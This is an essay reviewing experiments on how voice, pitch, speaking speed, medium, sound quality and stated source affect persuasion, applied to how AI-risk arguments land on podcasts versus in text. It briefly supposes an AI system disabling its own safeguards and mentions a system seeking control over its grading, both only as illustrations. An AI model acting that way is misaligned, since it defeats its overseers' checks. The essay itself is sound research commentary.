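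Reading before listening may help people notice mistakes in what they hear. In one experiment, participants read some questions and listened to others, with questions such as how many animals Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). They noticed 53% of the mistakes when reading and 43% when listening, but the gap appeared only among people who listened first. Geipel and Keysar think that reading first put people in an analytical frame of mind that lasted when they began listening. Reading a careful article about AI before playing a podcast might have the same benefit, though nobody seems to have tested this.

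The finding held in both Chinese and English, but it comes from a single research team, and no one else appears to have published a direct replication. Geipel and Keysar suggest that reading may encourage analysis because it demands more mental control than listening. Other psychologists had made a related claim, that a hard-to-read font improves logical reasoning by making people think harder. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in a database of replications, reports an effect of 0.64 in the original study but −0.03 in a much larger project. Geipel and Keysar could still be right about listening, but a large independent replication would be more informative than another small experiment of their own.

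### Difficult arguments and likeable speakers

Whether speech or text is more persuasive may depend on how hard the argument is to follow. The psychologists Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly tested this in *Communication modality as a determinant of message persuasiveness and message comprehensibility* (1976). They gave people an easy or a difficult version of a message in writing, on audiotape or on videotape. The difficult version was more persuasive in writing, and people understood it better that way. The easy version was most persuasive on video and least persuasive in writing, although people understood it equally well in every medium.

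This is a problem for anyone explaining AI risk on a podcast. The argument that training could lead a system to seek control over its own grading takes several steps, and a listener who misses one may find the conclusion baffling. A weaker argument, such as "Machines take over in all the films", is easy to follow at any speed. Audio or video could therefore weaken a good argument and help a bad one, if the good argument is harder to follow. Listeners can now pause and go back, which may narrow the gap.

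In *Communication modality as a determinant of persuasion* (1983), Chaiken and Eagly varied how likeable the speaker seemed. Likeable speakers were more persuasive on audio and video than in writing, while unlikeable speakers were more persuasive in writing. People who heard or saw the speaker also thought more about the speaker, so their opinion of the speaker affected their agreement more.

Later evidence from climate videos fits this explanation. In *More than scientists*, the characteristics of the people in the videos explained over 21% of the variation in how motivated each viewer felt to act. A set of message features, including length and a focus on the future, explained only 3%. The study had no written version for comparison, and the percentages depend partly on how much the speakers and messages varied. But if Chaiken and Eagly are right, the best medium for an AI risk claim depends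 on how well liked the speaker is, so a popular scientist would be more persuasive on a podcast than in an article, and the reverse would be true for an unpopular technology executive with the same message.

### Believing a recording and being persuaded by it

Video might persuade people because it shows that something really happened. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) distinguished between believing that a recording is genuine and agreeing with the speaker. For example, a viewer can be certain that Senator Bernie Sanders said public colleges should charge no tuition and still disagree with him.

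The researchers ran two experiments with a total of 7,609 Americans and 72 short clips. One used 48 political adverts on subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage, and the other used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. Each person received up to four messages. For each message, the researchers randomly showed them the video, a transcript that also described the important images, or nothing. Those who saw or read the message rated how sure they were that the event it depicted had happened, and everyone rated how far they agreed with its main claim.

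Compared with the transcript, video raised belief that the event had happened by 0.26 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second, but it raised agreement by only 0.08 and 0.11. The largest effect on agreement for any clip was smaller than the smallest effect on belief that the event had happened. The effects varied little with people's age, politics or performance on a test of reflective thinking.

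Compared with showing people nothing, the transcripts raised agreement by 0.07 and 0.14, and the videos raised it by about 0.15 and 0.25. Roughly half of the videos' effect therefore came from the words and the description of the images. The rest came from something else about video, perhaps the speaker's voice or face, or the music. The experiments cannot separate these because nobody received the audio alone.

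People can become much surer that a recording is genuine without changing their minds about the issue, because a speaker's opinion may be only weak evidence. For example, Sanders's support for free tuition is weak evidence that free tuition is a good policy. Similarly, a video of Christiano giving even odds of an AI takeover could fully convince viewers that he said so, yet leave them as sceptical as before about the takeover.

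Whether a recording is genuine matters more when the recorded event is itself the evidence. Suppose a viewer would put the chance of a future AI takeover at 30% if a reported incident of an AI system disabling its own safeguards really happened, and at 10% if it didn't. If a written report leaves her 60% sure that it happened, her overall estimate is 22%. If security footage makes her 80% sure, her estimate rises to 26%. In this invented example, becoming 20 points more confident in the incident raises her takeover estimate by 4 points without any mistake in her reasoning, and a convincing fake would raise it just as much.

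An experiment in *Soundtracking Policy* (2026) found a similar split. Adding background music to social media videos about homelessness and immigration arrests made some of them seem more credible and provoked stronger emotions, but it did not change support for any policy.

In a follow-up by Wittenberg with more than 2,000 Americans, video and text changed policy opinions equally well, both immediately and several days later (Zimmerman 2023, *Analyzing pathways to persuasion*). This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result. A study with two groups of 1,000 people who each give one answer can reliably detect only effects of about 0.13 or larger, so it could miss a real advantage of 0.08.

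The follow-up also found that the effects of both media faded only slightly over those days. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, likewise estimate that a short article or video clip can influence opinion for up to a week. A single podcast about AI risk could therefore still have some effect after a few days, though none of these studies can show whether it would last for months.

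Outside an experiment, people also choose what to watch and read. Wittenberg's 2023 dissertation, *Is the Medium Still the Message?*, found that political videos on Facebook tended to attract more interest than news articles. But when she gave people a choice in a controlled experiment, they showed no consistent preference for video. The Facebook videos may have done better because of their subjects or who posted them. If video does attract more attention, it could influence far more people than text, even if each person changes their mind by the same amount.

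### Hearing intelligence in a voice

A voice can also change what people think of the person speaking. Schroeder and Epley (2015), in *The Sound of Intellect*, recorded 18 business students explaining why their ideal employer should hire them. Visitors to a Chicago museum watched a video of one student, listened to the audio or read a transcript, and rated how competent, thoughtful and intelligent the student seemed. On a scale from −5 to 5, listeners gave an average of 0.91 and readers −0.70, a standardized effect of 0.60. Viewers gave an average of 1.09, which was not significantly higher than the listeners' rating.

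With only about 54 people in each group, the experiment probably overestimated the effect. A repeat with more people found an effect of 0.29. It also tested pitches the students had written themselves, in case a transcript makes good speech look clumsy, but these did no better than the transcripts.

Schroeder and Epley then had actors read the students' written pitches aloud. Compared with people who read the text, listeners thought the students were more intelligent, with an effect of 0.44, although the voice belonged to someone else. The effect was almost the same when ordinary museum visitors read the pitches aloud. An expressive narrator might therefore make the author of an essay on AI risk seem more intelligent. But a narrator who would read anything gives listeners no new reason to think the author is intelligent, as Goldman's argument about repeated testimony implies.

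The experimenters measured opinions of a speaker and didn't ask the museum visitors to accept a disputed claim. Listeners who think a speaker is intelligent may rely more on that person's judgment, especially if they can't follow the argument. But listeners who already know that Christiano is a leading researcher may learn less about his intelligence from his voice than an employer would from a stranger's.

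### How large the effects are

Hearing or seeing a speaker changed people's opinions of the speaker and the recording more than it changed their opinions of political claims. The effects on risk ratings and on trick questions were also fairly large, but those experiments were much smaller than the political ones.

| What people judged | Comparison | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's intellect | Audio with text | 0.29 to 0.60 higher |
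| Whether an event happened | Video with text | 0.26 to 0.28 higher |
| Agreement with a political or health claim | Video with text | 0.08 to 0.11 higher |
| Risk of new technologies | Audio with text | 0.23 to 0.36 lower |
| Correct answers to trick questions (in English) | Audio with text | 0.32 to 0.73 lower |

Listeners worried less about new technologies, while viewers moved towards whatever the political message said. These results need not conflict, because the technology descriptions took no side and the political messages did. A warning about AI also takes a side, so the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, which tested the political messages, are a better guide to how people would respond to one.

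The studies disagree about familiar subjects. Geipel and colleagues found no effect of hearing about nuclear energy or pesticides, while Wittenberg and colleagues found a small effect of video even on familiar political issues. The difference could be due to the pictures in video, or to sample size. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.08 takes about 2,500 people per group, and Geipel and colleagues had fewer than 200. Their experiment rules out a large effect for familiar technologies, but not an effect as small as the one video had on political opinions.

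It is also unclear whether speech or video is always more persuasive than text. Chaiken and Eagly found that text was more persuasive when the message was difficult, while the short adverts and clips Wittenberg and colleagues used were probably easy to follow. A review of health videos, *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, mentions earlier findings that video had smaller effects than text, perhaps because readers have to imagine what viewers see. A technical argument for AI risk may well be more persuasive as text.

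If answers to a question about the chance of an AI takeover had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an effect of 0.08 to 0.11 standard deviations would move the average by 2 or 3 points. An effect of 0.36, the largest that Geipel and colleagues found for risk, would move it by 9. The smaller estimate is the better guess for a short, simple message, because it is based on far more people and on messages that tried to persuade them. For a long and difficult argument, even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

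## Experiments that change the voice and keep the words

Video adds a face and sometimes music to a voice. To study the voice alone, researchers can ask somebody to read the same text in two ways, which produces natural speech but changes loudness, pitch and speed together. They can also edit a single recording with software to change one feature at a time, but they must then guess how much real speakers vary that feature.

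### Reading to persuade

Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, asked 24 people to read a favourable review of a television aloud twice without changing the words. In random order, they read it once as they normally would and once while trying to persuade a listener to buy the television, with a chance of a $50 gift card if they succeeded. Each of 713 online participants then heard one recording and rated the television from 1 to 7.

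The ratings averaged 5.17 after a persuasive reading and 5.01 after an ordinary one, a standardized effect of 0.15 that only just passed the 5% significance threshold. Half the listeners had first seen a notice that the manufacturer had paid the reviewer. The notice lowered ratings by about as much as the persuasive voice raised them, but it did not measurably weaken the effect of the voice.

In a second experiment, with 1,104 listeners, some reviewers said they wanted to convince the listener to buy the television. Saying so lowered ratings by 0.32 standard deviations, while a persuasive voice raised them by 0.18. Again, there was no sign that the voice had less effect on listeners who had been warned.

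Van Zant and Berger conclude that a persuasive voice works about equally well whether or not listeners know the speaker's motive, but their experiments were too small to establish this. If the payment notice had eliminated the voice's effect, the first experiment would have had only about an even chance of detecting the change. The second would probably have detected it, but probably not a reduction by half.

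The third experiment gave listeners more reason to be careful. Forty-five speakers tried two short tasks, guessing people's emotions from their faces or from their posture, and wrote a few sentences in favour of the faces task. About half tried to make their text persuasive. Everyone then recorded their own text in an ordinary voice and a persuasive one. The 1,086 listeners knew they might have to do one of the tasks themselves and that the speaker might have a financial motive. The persuasive voice still made them more favourable to the faces task, with an effect of 0.28, whereas the attempts at persuasive writing had no detectable effect. Listeners also found it more obvious after a persuasive reading that the speaker wanted to influence them.

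In the final experiment, 1,313 listeners chose which task to do. After a persuasive reading, 81% chose the one the speaker recommended, compared with 76% after an ordinary reading, so the voice changed the choice of about one listener in twenty. The recordings came from only two speakers, whom Van Zant and Berger had selected from a group of 44 because their loudness changed by a typical amount between readings and their other vocal features changed little. Van Zant and Berger acknowledge that these two may have been unusually persuasive.

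### Loudness and conviction

In the first three experiments, people who were trying to persuade spoke louder, varied their loudness more, raised their pitch and talked slightly faster, according to software measurements of the recordings. Only loudness and its variation predicted how listeners responded.

The differences in loudness were small. When Van Zant and Berger recorded new speakers with microphones clipped to their shirts, persuasive readings averaged 71.9 decibels and ordinary ones 70.9. In the first three experiments, loudness and its variation together accounted for only about a tenth of the effect on attitudes. The rest may have come from details that averages miss, such as which words a speaker stressed.

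Speaking louder may not be the usual way to sound confident. Xiaoming Jiang describes a study in which 60 listeners accurately recognised how confident speakers were trying to sound. The confident voices were lower in pitch and faster than the unconfident ones, but they were quieter and varied less in loudness. People may speak differently when they want to sound sure of a fact than when they want to sell a television.

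In all four experiments by Van Zant and Berger, listeners thought the persuasive readers sounded more confident, by between 0.19 and 0.49 standard deviations. In the last experiment, listeners also thought these readers were more sincere, by 0.43 standard deviations. Listeners seem to have reasoned that someone who sounded so sure must really have enjoyed the task, and that they would probably enjoy it too. The persuasive readers also seemed more likeable and knowledgeable, but those impressions did not explain what listeners chose. Listeners who found a speaker pushy were less likely to follow the recommendation.

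This explanation rests on a statistical analysis of listeners' ratings, so the cause could run the other way. Listeners may have rated the reviewer as more confident because they found the television appealing.

Another person's enjoyment of a task is reasonable evidence that you will enjoy it, and their tone of voice can reveal that enjoyment. A speaker's conviction that AI is dangerous is weaker evidence that it is. Many listeners will also already know the speaker's view, as anyone who has read a headline about Christiano knows his. If the explanation is right, a persuasive delivery should therefore add less to his argument than to an unknown podcaster's, whose real opinion is unclear.

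Van Zant and Berger suggest that different vocal features matter when a question has a correct answer. Listeners may then look for signs of competence, such as fast speech, few pauses and a falling pitch at the end of sentences. The question of whether AI systems will take control has a correct answer, so experiments on pitch and speed may be more relevant than experiments on loudness.

### Low voices and attentive listeners

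Low-pitched voices can persuade people whether they are barely listening or listening carefully. Guyer, Fabrigar and Vaughan-Johnston (2019), in *Speech Rate, Intonation, and Pitch*, tested this by editing recordings to make the same speaker's voice higher or lower. Some listeners had to remember an eight-digit number while they listened, and the researchers told them that nobody was likely to read their answers. Others listened without distractions and were made to feel responsible for their answers.

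The low voice sounded more confident to both groups and persuaded both more. In the distracted group, it changed people's attitudes without making their thoughts about the message more favourable. Attentive listeners had more favourable thoughts after hearing the low voice, and those thoughts accounted for the change in their attitudes. The elaboration likelihood model predicts this pattern. But listeners wrote down their thoughts after giving their opinion, so some attentive listeners may have been justifying an answer they had already given.

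In a later review, Guyer and colleagues cite similar evidence from advertising, where Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that a low pitch made attentive listeners' thoughts more favourable. Oddly, the speakers Van Zant and Berger recorded raised their pitch when they tried to persuade. This did not measurably reduce their persuasiveness, perhaps because the rise was less than one semitone.

The review also describes two experiments by Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues in which a confident voice sometimes made no difference to attentive listeners. Participants heard about a course in either public speaking or photography, in either a confident voice that was low and fast or a high, slow one. The researchers encouraged careful listening by saying that few people were taking part, so each answer was especially important. The confident voice made the public-speaking course more appealing but had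 no effect on opinions of the photography course. The researchers found this first with Canadians and then with Spanish speakers.

Listeners who think hard about AI risk claims may still be swayed by the voice, even though a speaker's confidence is no more relevant to most of those claims than it is to photography. Attentive listeners in the pitch experiments were swayed by a low voice that also had no bearing on the subject. The photography experiments may have been too small to detect a modest effect, or the course description may have left little room for interpretation.

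A voice probably matters most where an argument is open to interpretation. In the argument about AI training, the part open to interpretation is the claim that a system will come to aim at high scores, because the same experiments can look alarming or reassuring. So the pitch experiments are probably the better guide to how an attentive layperson would respond.

A speaker's voice may still influence people who have already read the argument. In another experiment that Guyer and colleagues describe, participants read a passage for or against compulsory final exams and wrote down their thoughts. They then heard the same passage in a confident or an unconfident voice. The confident voice made people surer of what they had already thought, which made those with favourable thoughts more favourable to the exams and those with unfavourable thoughts more opposed.

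### Falling pitch and stronger arguments

These experiments show whether a voice changes attitudes, but not whether it makes people better or worse at judging arguments. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on judgment directly in *Falling Vocal Intonation Signals Speaker Confidence and Conditionally Boosts Persuasion*. They edited recordings so that the pitch of the last word in many sentences either fell, which sounds confident, or rose, as in a question. They combined each version with strong or weak arguments and did nothing to make listeners especially attentive or distracted.

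One strong argument for a tax on junk food was that it would pay for several healthy lifestyle programmes, and the message cited an Oxford professor. In the weak version, the tax would only partly fund programmes that would reach few people, and the message cited an unnamed student. Listeners rated the proposal from 1 to 7. The table gives the difference between the average ratings after strong and weak arguments, a measure of discernment.

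| Listeners and proposal | Falling pitch | Rising pitch |
|---|---|---|
| 277 students in Spain, junk food tax | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| 321 students in Canada, student work scheme | 1.57 | 0.71 |
| British online workers, junk food tax, 75% of sentences edited | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| British online workers, junk food tax, 25% of sentences edited | 0.39 | 0.67 |

In the first two experiments, where the researchers edited about half the sentences or slightly more, falling pitch widened the gap between strong and weak arguments without making the message more persuasive overall. Among the Canadian students, it raised ratings by 0.38 after strong arguments and lowered them by 0.47 after weak ones. With falling pitch, 76% of these students' thoughts were relevant to the proposal, compared with 67% with rising pitch. The researchers think listeners paid closer attention because a confident speaker seemed more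 worth listening to.

The third experiment, with 447 British workers, found the same pattern when the researchers edited three quarters of the sentences, but not when they edited one quarter. They interpret this as a threshold, since a few falling sentences may not be enough to make a speaker sound confident. But listeners rated the speaker as more confident even with a quarter of the sentences edited, so the lack of any benefit is slightly puzzling.

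A confident voice could therefore help people judge AI risk arguments, but this evidence is fragile. The experiments had between about 55 and 80 people for each combination of voice and argument, enough to detect only a very large change in discernment, of at least 0.6 standard deviations. The researchers did not preregister their analyses, and the interaction was only just significant in two of the three experiments. They disclose a fourth study that did not find the effect alone, though the result held when they pooled all four.

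People judged arguments to be better when the speaker sounded sure than when every other sentence sounded like a question. But none of the experiments included an unedited voice, so the whole difference could come from rising pitch making the arguments seem worse. In that case, a lecturer who already speaks normally would gain nothing by sounding more confident. The meaning of rising pitch also varies. In Australian English, speakers can use it to check that the listener has understood.

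### Fast talkers

Fast speech also tends to sound confident, but it can make people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. In 1976 Norman Miller and colleagues reported that fast talkers were more persuasive and seemed more credible. But in 1991 and 1995 Smith and Shaffer used software to speed up recordings and found that fast speech could make people examine a message less closely. When it did, strong arguments became less persuasive and weak ones more so. The 1995 study compared 180 with 220 words a minute.

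In *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages*, Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024) suspected that earlier researchers had disagreed because most had compared only two speeds. In one experiment, 332 Canadian students heard a woman argue, at one of four speeds, for a scheme in which students would work for their university in return for lower fees. The quality of the arguments accounted for 3% of the variation in attitudes at 113 words a minute, 15% at 148, 10% at 192 and 6% at 197. Students distinguished strong arguments from weak ones best at a moderate speed, but the drop between 192 and 197 looks partly due to chance, because few people would notice an extra five words a minute.

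In a second experiment, with students in Spain, the gap between strong and weak arguments was about the same at 113 and 174 words a minute and narrower at 202. The researchers had registered this experiment in advance but had predicted a steady effect of speed rather than one that rises and then falls.

They then pooled these experiments with four others, for a total of 3,958 participants. Not every experiment showed the pattern, but the combined data did (p = 0.031). The effect was modest. Their estimates imply that playing a recording 25 percentage points faster than the studies' average would narrow the roughly 1-point gap between strong and weak arguments by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

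Fast speech seems to have made listeners less sensitive to the difference between strong and weak arguments by making the message harder to follow. Listeners who said they could follow it distinguished more sharply between the two, and their reported ability to follow it explained the effect of speed better than how confident the speaker sounded. The arguments in these experiments were about tuition fees and class sizes. An argument about how training shapes an AI system's aims is harder to follow at any speed, so fast delivery could interfere more with how listeners judge it.

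Many podcast listeners speed up what they hear. At one and a half times normal speed, a recording of 174 words a minute plays at 261, well above the fastest speech in these studies, about 218. People who have listened this way for years may have adapted to it, and they can slow down for a difficult passage. A newcomer to the subject would be wise to play a technical argument about AI at normal speed.

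Guyer and colleagues suggest that speakers might also exploit the effect by presenting their own strong arguments at a moderate pace and rushing through their opponent's. Nobody has tested whether this works, but listeners to a debate about AI risk could watch for it.

### Accents and bad microphones

In *Why Don't We Believe Non-Native Speakers?* (2010), Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar found that listeners thought trivia statements such as "Ants don't sleep" were less likely to be true when the speaker had a foreign accent, even though the speakers were only reciting what somebody else had written. Lev-Ari and Keysar argue that listeners mistook the effort of understanding an accent for doubt about the claim. Listeners who were warned about this corrected for a mild accent but not for a heavy one.

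Later results have been mixed. Souza and Markman (2013) did not find that a foreign accent made statements less believable, and neither did Stocker (2017) in Switzerland. We can't yet assume that an AI researcher with a foreign accent is at a disadvantage, especially among listeners used to that accent.

The evidence about sound quality is more consistent. Eryn Newman and Norbert Schwarz (2018, *Good Sound, Good Research*) played people recordings of scientists' conference talks and radio interviews, with either good or poor sound. When the sound was poor, listeners thought less of both the scientist and the research. Bild and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect on judgments of court witnesses. Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2025) found that a tinny microphone made speakers seem less intelligent and less credible.

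The sound quality of a recording is almost no evidence about whether a speaker's claims about AI are true. But it could affect which side of the debate people find credible if established companies and institutions have better studios than their critics. These experiments mostly measured impressions of speakers and their work, so they do not show how much a better microphone would change anyone's estimate of the risk.

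### When a better impression doesn't persuade

A large field experiment gives reason to doubt that a voice persuades people by giving them a better impression of the speaker, as researchers often infer. In *Listen for a change?*, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) had trained canvassers talk with 1,485 Americans about unauthorized immigration in video conversations of about ten minutes. The researchers randomized whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgment to the participant's opinions.

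The story reduced prejudice and changed people's views on policy, and the effects were still there five weeks later. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and think more about the issue, but it didn't make the story more persuasive.

The experiment tested good listening, which changes what both people say, rather than tone of voice. It therefore doesn't refute the finding that a confident reading can persuade people to buy a television. But it does show that people can come to see a speaker more favorably, and think more, without changing their minds. People may think highly of an AI safety campaigner who comes across as warm and attentive, yet not change their opinion of AI.

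### From televisions to AI takeover

If the effects that Van Zant and Berger found applied to estimates of the probability of AI takeover, a persuasive reading would raise the average estimate by about 4 to 7 percentage points, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points. That is probably too high for a well-known speaker on a well-known subject. Listeners in their experiments had no previous opinion of the television or the task, and the speaker's enthusiasm was useful information about both. People who have already heard a lot about AI have more information to weigh against a speaker's tone of voice.

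Higher stakes could strengthen or weaken the voice's effect. People who think AI might kill them have a strong reason to examine the argument, which should make them less likely to use the voice as a shortcut. But they can't test a takeover claim the way they could test a television, so they may depend more on whether the speaker seems to know the subject.

The effects of a voice may also be brief. The experiments on loudness, pitch and speed measured attitudes or choices within minutes of the recording. The effect of the immigration story lasted five weeks, but listeners could remember the story and think about it again. People may not remember that a speaker's pitch fell at the end of each sentence, although if the voice made them pay closer attention, the opinion they formed could outlast their memory of it.

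The small number of voices is another source of uncertainty. Van Zant and Berger recorded dozens of speakers for their first three experiments, but the studies that compared strong and weak arguments used very few. One woman recorded the messages in both of the main speed experiments, and one man recorded the junk food messages. Largely the same researchers ran the recent studies of pitch, intonation and speed, so an independent team using many speakers could get considerably different results.

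The strong and weak arguments also differ in how desirable the outcome is, the same problem Areni and Lutz found in the exam arguments. In the strong case for the student work scheme, classes would be smaller, while in the weak one, students would lose a substantial amount of leisure time. A falling pitch might help people notice what a speaker claims about AI without helping them judge whether the claim is true.

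Even on this limited evidence, sounding confident has no single effect on how well listeners tell strong arguments from weak ones. When researchers tested both kinds of argument, falling pitch and very fast speech had opposite effects. No one has run this test on the louder, more varied delivery that people naturally adopt when they try to persuade. A speaker who wants listeners to judge an AI risk argument on its merits has better reason to speak at a moderate pace into a decent microphone than to practise sounding certain.

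## Experiments on who people think is speaking

Researchers study source cues by giving everyone the same message and changing only what they say about who it comes from.

### Oppenheimer and Pravda

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, ran an early experiment of this kind at Yale. Each student read four short articles that named the author or publication at the end. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic-powered submarine. Some students read that it came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated as trustworthy. Others read that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which only 1% trusted.

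Sixty-one students gave their opinions before reading the articles, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. Hovland and Weiss counted how often students moved towards an article's conclusion and subtracted how often they moved away from it. Immediately after reading, this net change was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The gap was widest for the submarine article, at 36% when it was attributed to Oppenheimer and zero when it was attributed to *Pravda*. The effect was slightly reversed for an article on the future of cinemas, where a film-gossip columnist changed more minds than *Fortune* magazine, perhaps because students thought a film columnist would know about cinemas.

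Students learned almost as much from a distrusted source as from a trusted one, answering 82% of factual questions correctly compared with 84%. They apparently took in the material attributed to *Pravda* but didn't believe it.

The submarine question resembles many AI risk claims because it was a technical question about a new technology, and few of the students could have answered it themselves. Four weeks later, trusted sources no longer had an advantage. Net change from the students' original opinions had fallen to 12.3% for trusted sources and risen to 14.0% for distrusted ones.

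### How distrust wears off

Carl Hovland had seen something similar in American soldiers during the Second World War. Their opinions had changed more nine weeks after they watched an army propaganda film than five days after, and he and his colleagues called this delayed increase the sleeper effect. They suspected that the soldiers had forgotten where the information came from. At Yale, however, most students could still name the source after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss concluded that students remembered the source if asked but no longer thought of it when considering the subject. If so, reminding them of the source should bring the distrust back.

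The Yale experiment is weak evidence that people come to believe a source they once distrusted. It had no comparison group of students who read nothing, so opinions could have changed for other reasons. Hovland and Weiss also tested whether agreement with trusted and distrusted sources changed differently over time, but not whether agreement with distrusted sources rose significantly.

*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) describes two kinds of sleeper effect. In the weaker kind, the relative sleeper effect, a message from a distrusted source loses less influence over time than one from a trusted source. In an absolute sleeper effect, people who distrusted the source become more persuaded over time, and a comparison group changes less. Some earlier reviewers found the effect so unreliable that they advised researchers to assume it didn't exist.

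Kumkale and Albarracín combined the available studies and found that persuasion increased over time only when the arguments were convincing and the reason for distrust was strong enough to limit their effect at first. The increase was larger among people who were able and motivated to think about the message, and when people learned the reason for distrust after the message. In 17 experiments by Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues, the effect appeared mostly when the reason for distrust came last.

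If a podcast guest gives a strong argument that AI is safe, and the host mentions at the end that the guest owns shares in an AI company, a careful listener may discount the argument that evening but remember it a month later without thinking of the shares. The host could reduce this risk by mentioning the shares first. The order probably matters less with a speaker like Hinton, who is closely identified with one position. Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when thinking about an issue automatically brings the speaker to mind.

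The effect of a label can fade in the same way. In *Source memory for advertisements*, people rated product claims much less credible when a label identified them as advertising, but the label had far less influence in a later test. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* also reports that warnings on fake news stories help only briefly.

### Expertise matters less when people have a stake

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) played 145 University of Missouri students a tape recommending a compulsory exam for final-year students. The same man read every version, but the stated source varied. Some students were told that the tape was based on a report by a high-school class, and others that the report came from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor.

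The researchers also told half the students that the exam might begin the following year and the other half that it might begin in ten years, long after they would have left. The table shows average agreement on a standardized scale, where students who heard no tape scored −0.18.

| Possible start | Arguments | Expert commission | High-school class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
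| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments raised agreement by about 1.1 compared with weak ones, while the expert source raised it by only 0.1. Among students with nothing at stake, the expert source raised agreement by about 0.7 and strong arguments by about 0.3. When these students thought the expert commission had written the report, weak arguments persuaded them almost as well as strong ones.

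The elaboration likelihood model predicts this pattern, but each combination had only about 18 students, and the difference in expertise's effect between high and low stakes only just reached statistical significance. Chaiken (1980) similarly found that likeable speakers were more persuasive than unlikeable ones among people with little at stake, while people with more at stake responded to the number of arguments.

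If the pattern holds for AI, who gives a warning may affect people's judgment more when the danger is distant than when it is near. Someone who hears that AI systems may take control within three years has more reason to examine the argument than someone who hears that it may happen in fifty.

The arguments also changed what students thought of the speaker. On an 11-point scale, they rated him 1.1 points more qualified when the report came from the commission, but 2.7 points more qualified when the arguments were strong. A little-known researcher with a good case may seem more expert than a famous one with a poor case, at least to listeners who can tell strong arguments from weak ones. Students' ratings of the quality of his voice had almost no relation to whether they agreed with him.

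Later evidence suggests that stakes matter in fewer cases. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 54 sets of data from studies that measured opinion at least twice after a message. It found that people's motivation and ability to think changed the influence of a credible source only if they had no existing opinion and couldn't form one from the message. In those cases the source's influence also faded quickly. A trusted speaker may still sway people who already have views on AI, but the size of the effect probably won't depend on how hard they are thinking.

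*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reports that the average effect of source credibility in Kumkale and colleagues' review, when measured immediately, was 0.35 or 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the statistical method. On a 100-point question about AI takeover with a standard deviation of 25, that would be 9 to 11 points, more than the 4 to 7 points suggested by the experiments on persuasive voices. But Kumkale and colleagues excluded studies in which participants hadn't noticed any difference in credibility, and researchers often choose extreme contrasts, such as Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, that podcast listeners seldom face.

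### A warning about AI from a scientist or a journalist

A more ordinary contrast made almost no difference in an experiment on a harm that people attribute to AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 American adults through the online platform Prolific for *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a discussion paper from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics. About 430 people read each of four short texts, and another 426 read nothing.

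Two of the texts warned that AI could use as much electricity as a whole country. Using AI for every Google search, for example, would take 29.2 terawatt-hours a year, about as much as Ireland uses. One text attributed the figures to a scientist's analysis and the other to a news article. The other two texts argued that AI could cut energy use and emissions from buildings, one citing a scientific study and the other a news article. Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The table shows how much each text shifted the average rating compared with people who read nothing, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

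| Text and question | Scientific source | News source |
|---|---|---|
| Positive text: AI's effect on the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative text: AI's effect on the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| Negative text: AI's effect on humanity | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| Negative text: stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +7.6 | +3.3 |

The standard errors imply that individual answers about the environment had a standard deviation of nearly 60 points. The warning therefore lowered the average answer by about half a standard deviation, while changing its source made a difference of less than 0.04 standard deviations. By the rule of thumb for sample size, an experiment with groups this large could reliably detect a source effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. The experiment rules out an effect as large as the average in the review by Kumkale and colleagues, but it could have missed a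 small one.

The scientist seems to have increased support for regulation more than the journalist did, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Across all the outcomes, the only significant difference Brodeur and colleagues found between the sources was in how much the positive text made people prefer an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, one significant difference is unsurprising. They also cite an earlier study in which the content of a message affected people's home heating choices but the messenger did not.

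Before reading anything, people in the comparison group rated their trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and from news media at 47. Even so, participants may have assumed that a journalist had taken the electricity figures from a scientist, so both versions seemed to have the same origin. Precise figures may also have made the source seem less important.

Warnings about AI takeover contain few figures of this kind. Readers can imagine someone measuring the electricity data centres use, but nobody can measure whether a future system will try to take control, so readers may rely more on who is making the claim. The participants also read these texts rather than hearing them, and answered straight away. The experiment is still the closest evidence on how information about the source affects people's judgement of a claim about harm from AI, and it gives little reason to think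 that replacing "journalist" with "scientist" would change many minds.

### AI as the stated source

People may respond differently to text or speech when they know it comes from software. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment in which every participant had a short conversation with ChatGPT about a false or unsupported political belief. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to ChatGPT, and others that they were talking to a human expert or a layperson.

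People became less sure of their false beliefs no matter who they thought they were talking to, and 29% switched to a more accurate belief. The change was larger among those who thought they were talking to a human expert, but not among those who thought they were talking to ChatGPT. The false beliefs included claims about voter fraud, but none of the examples Goel gives is about AI.

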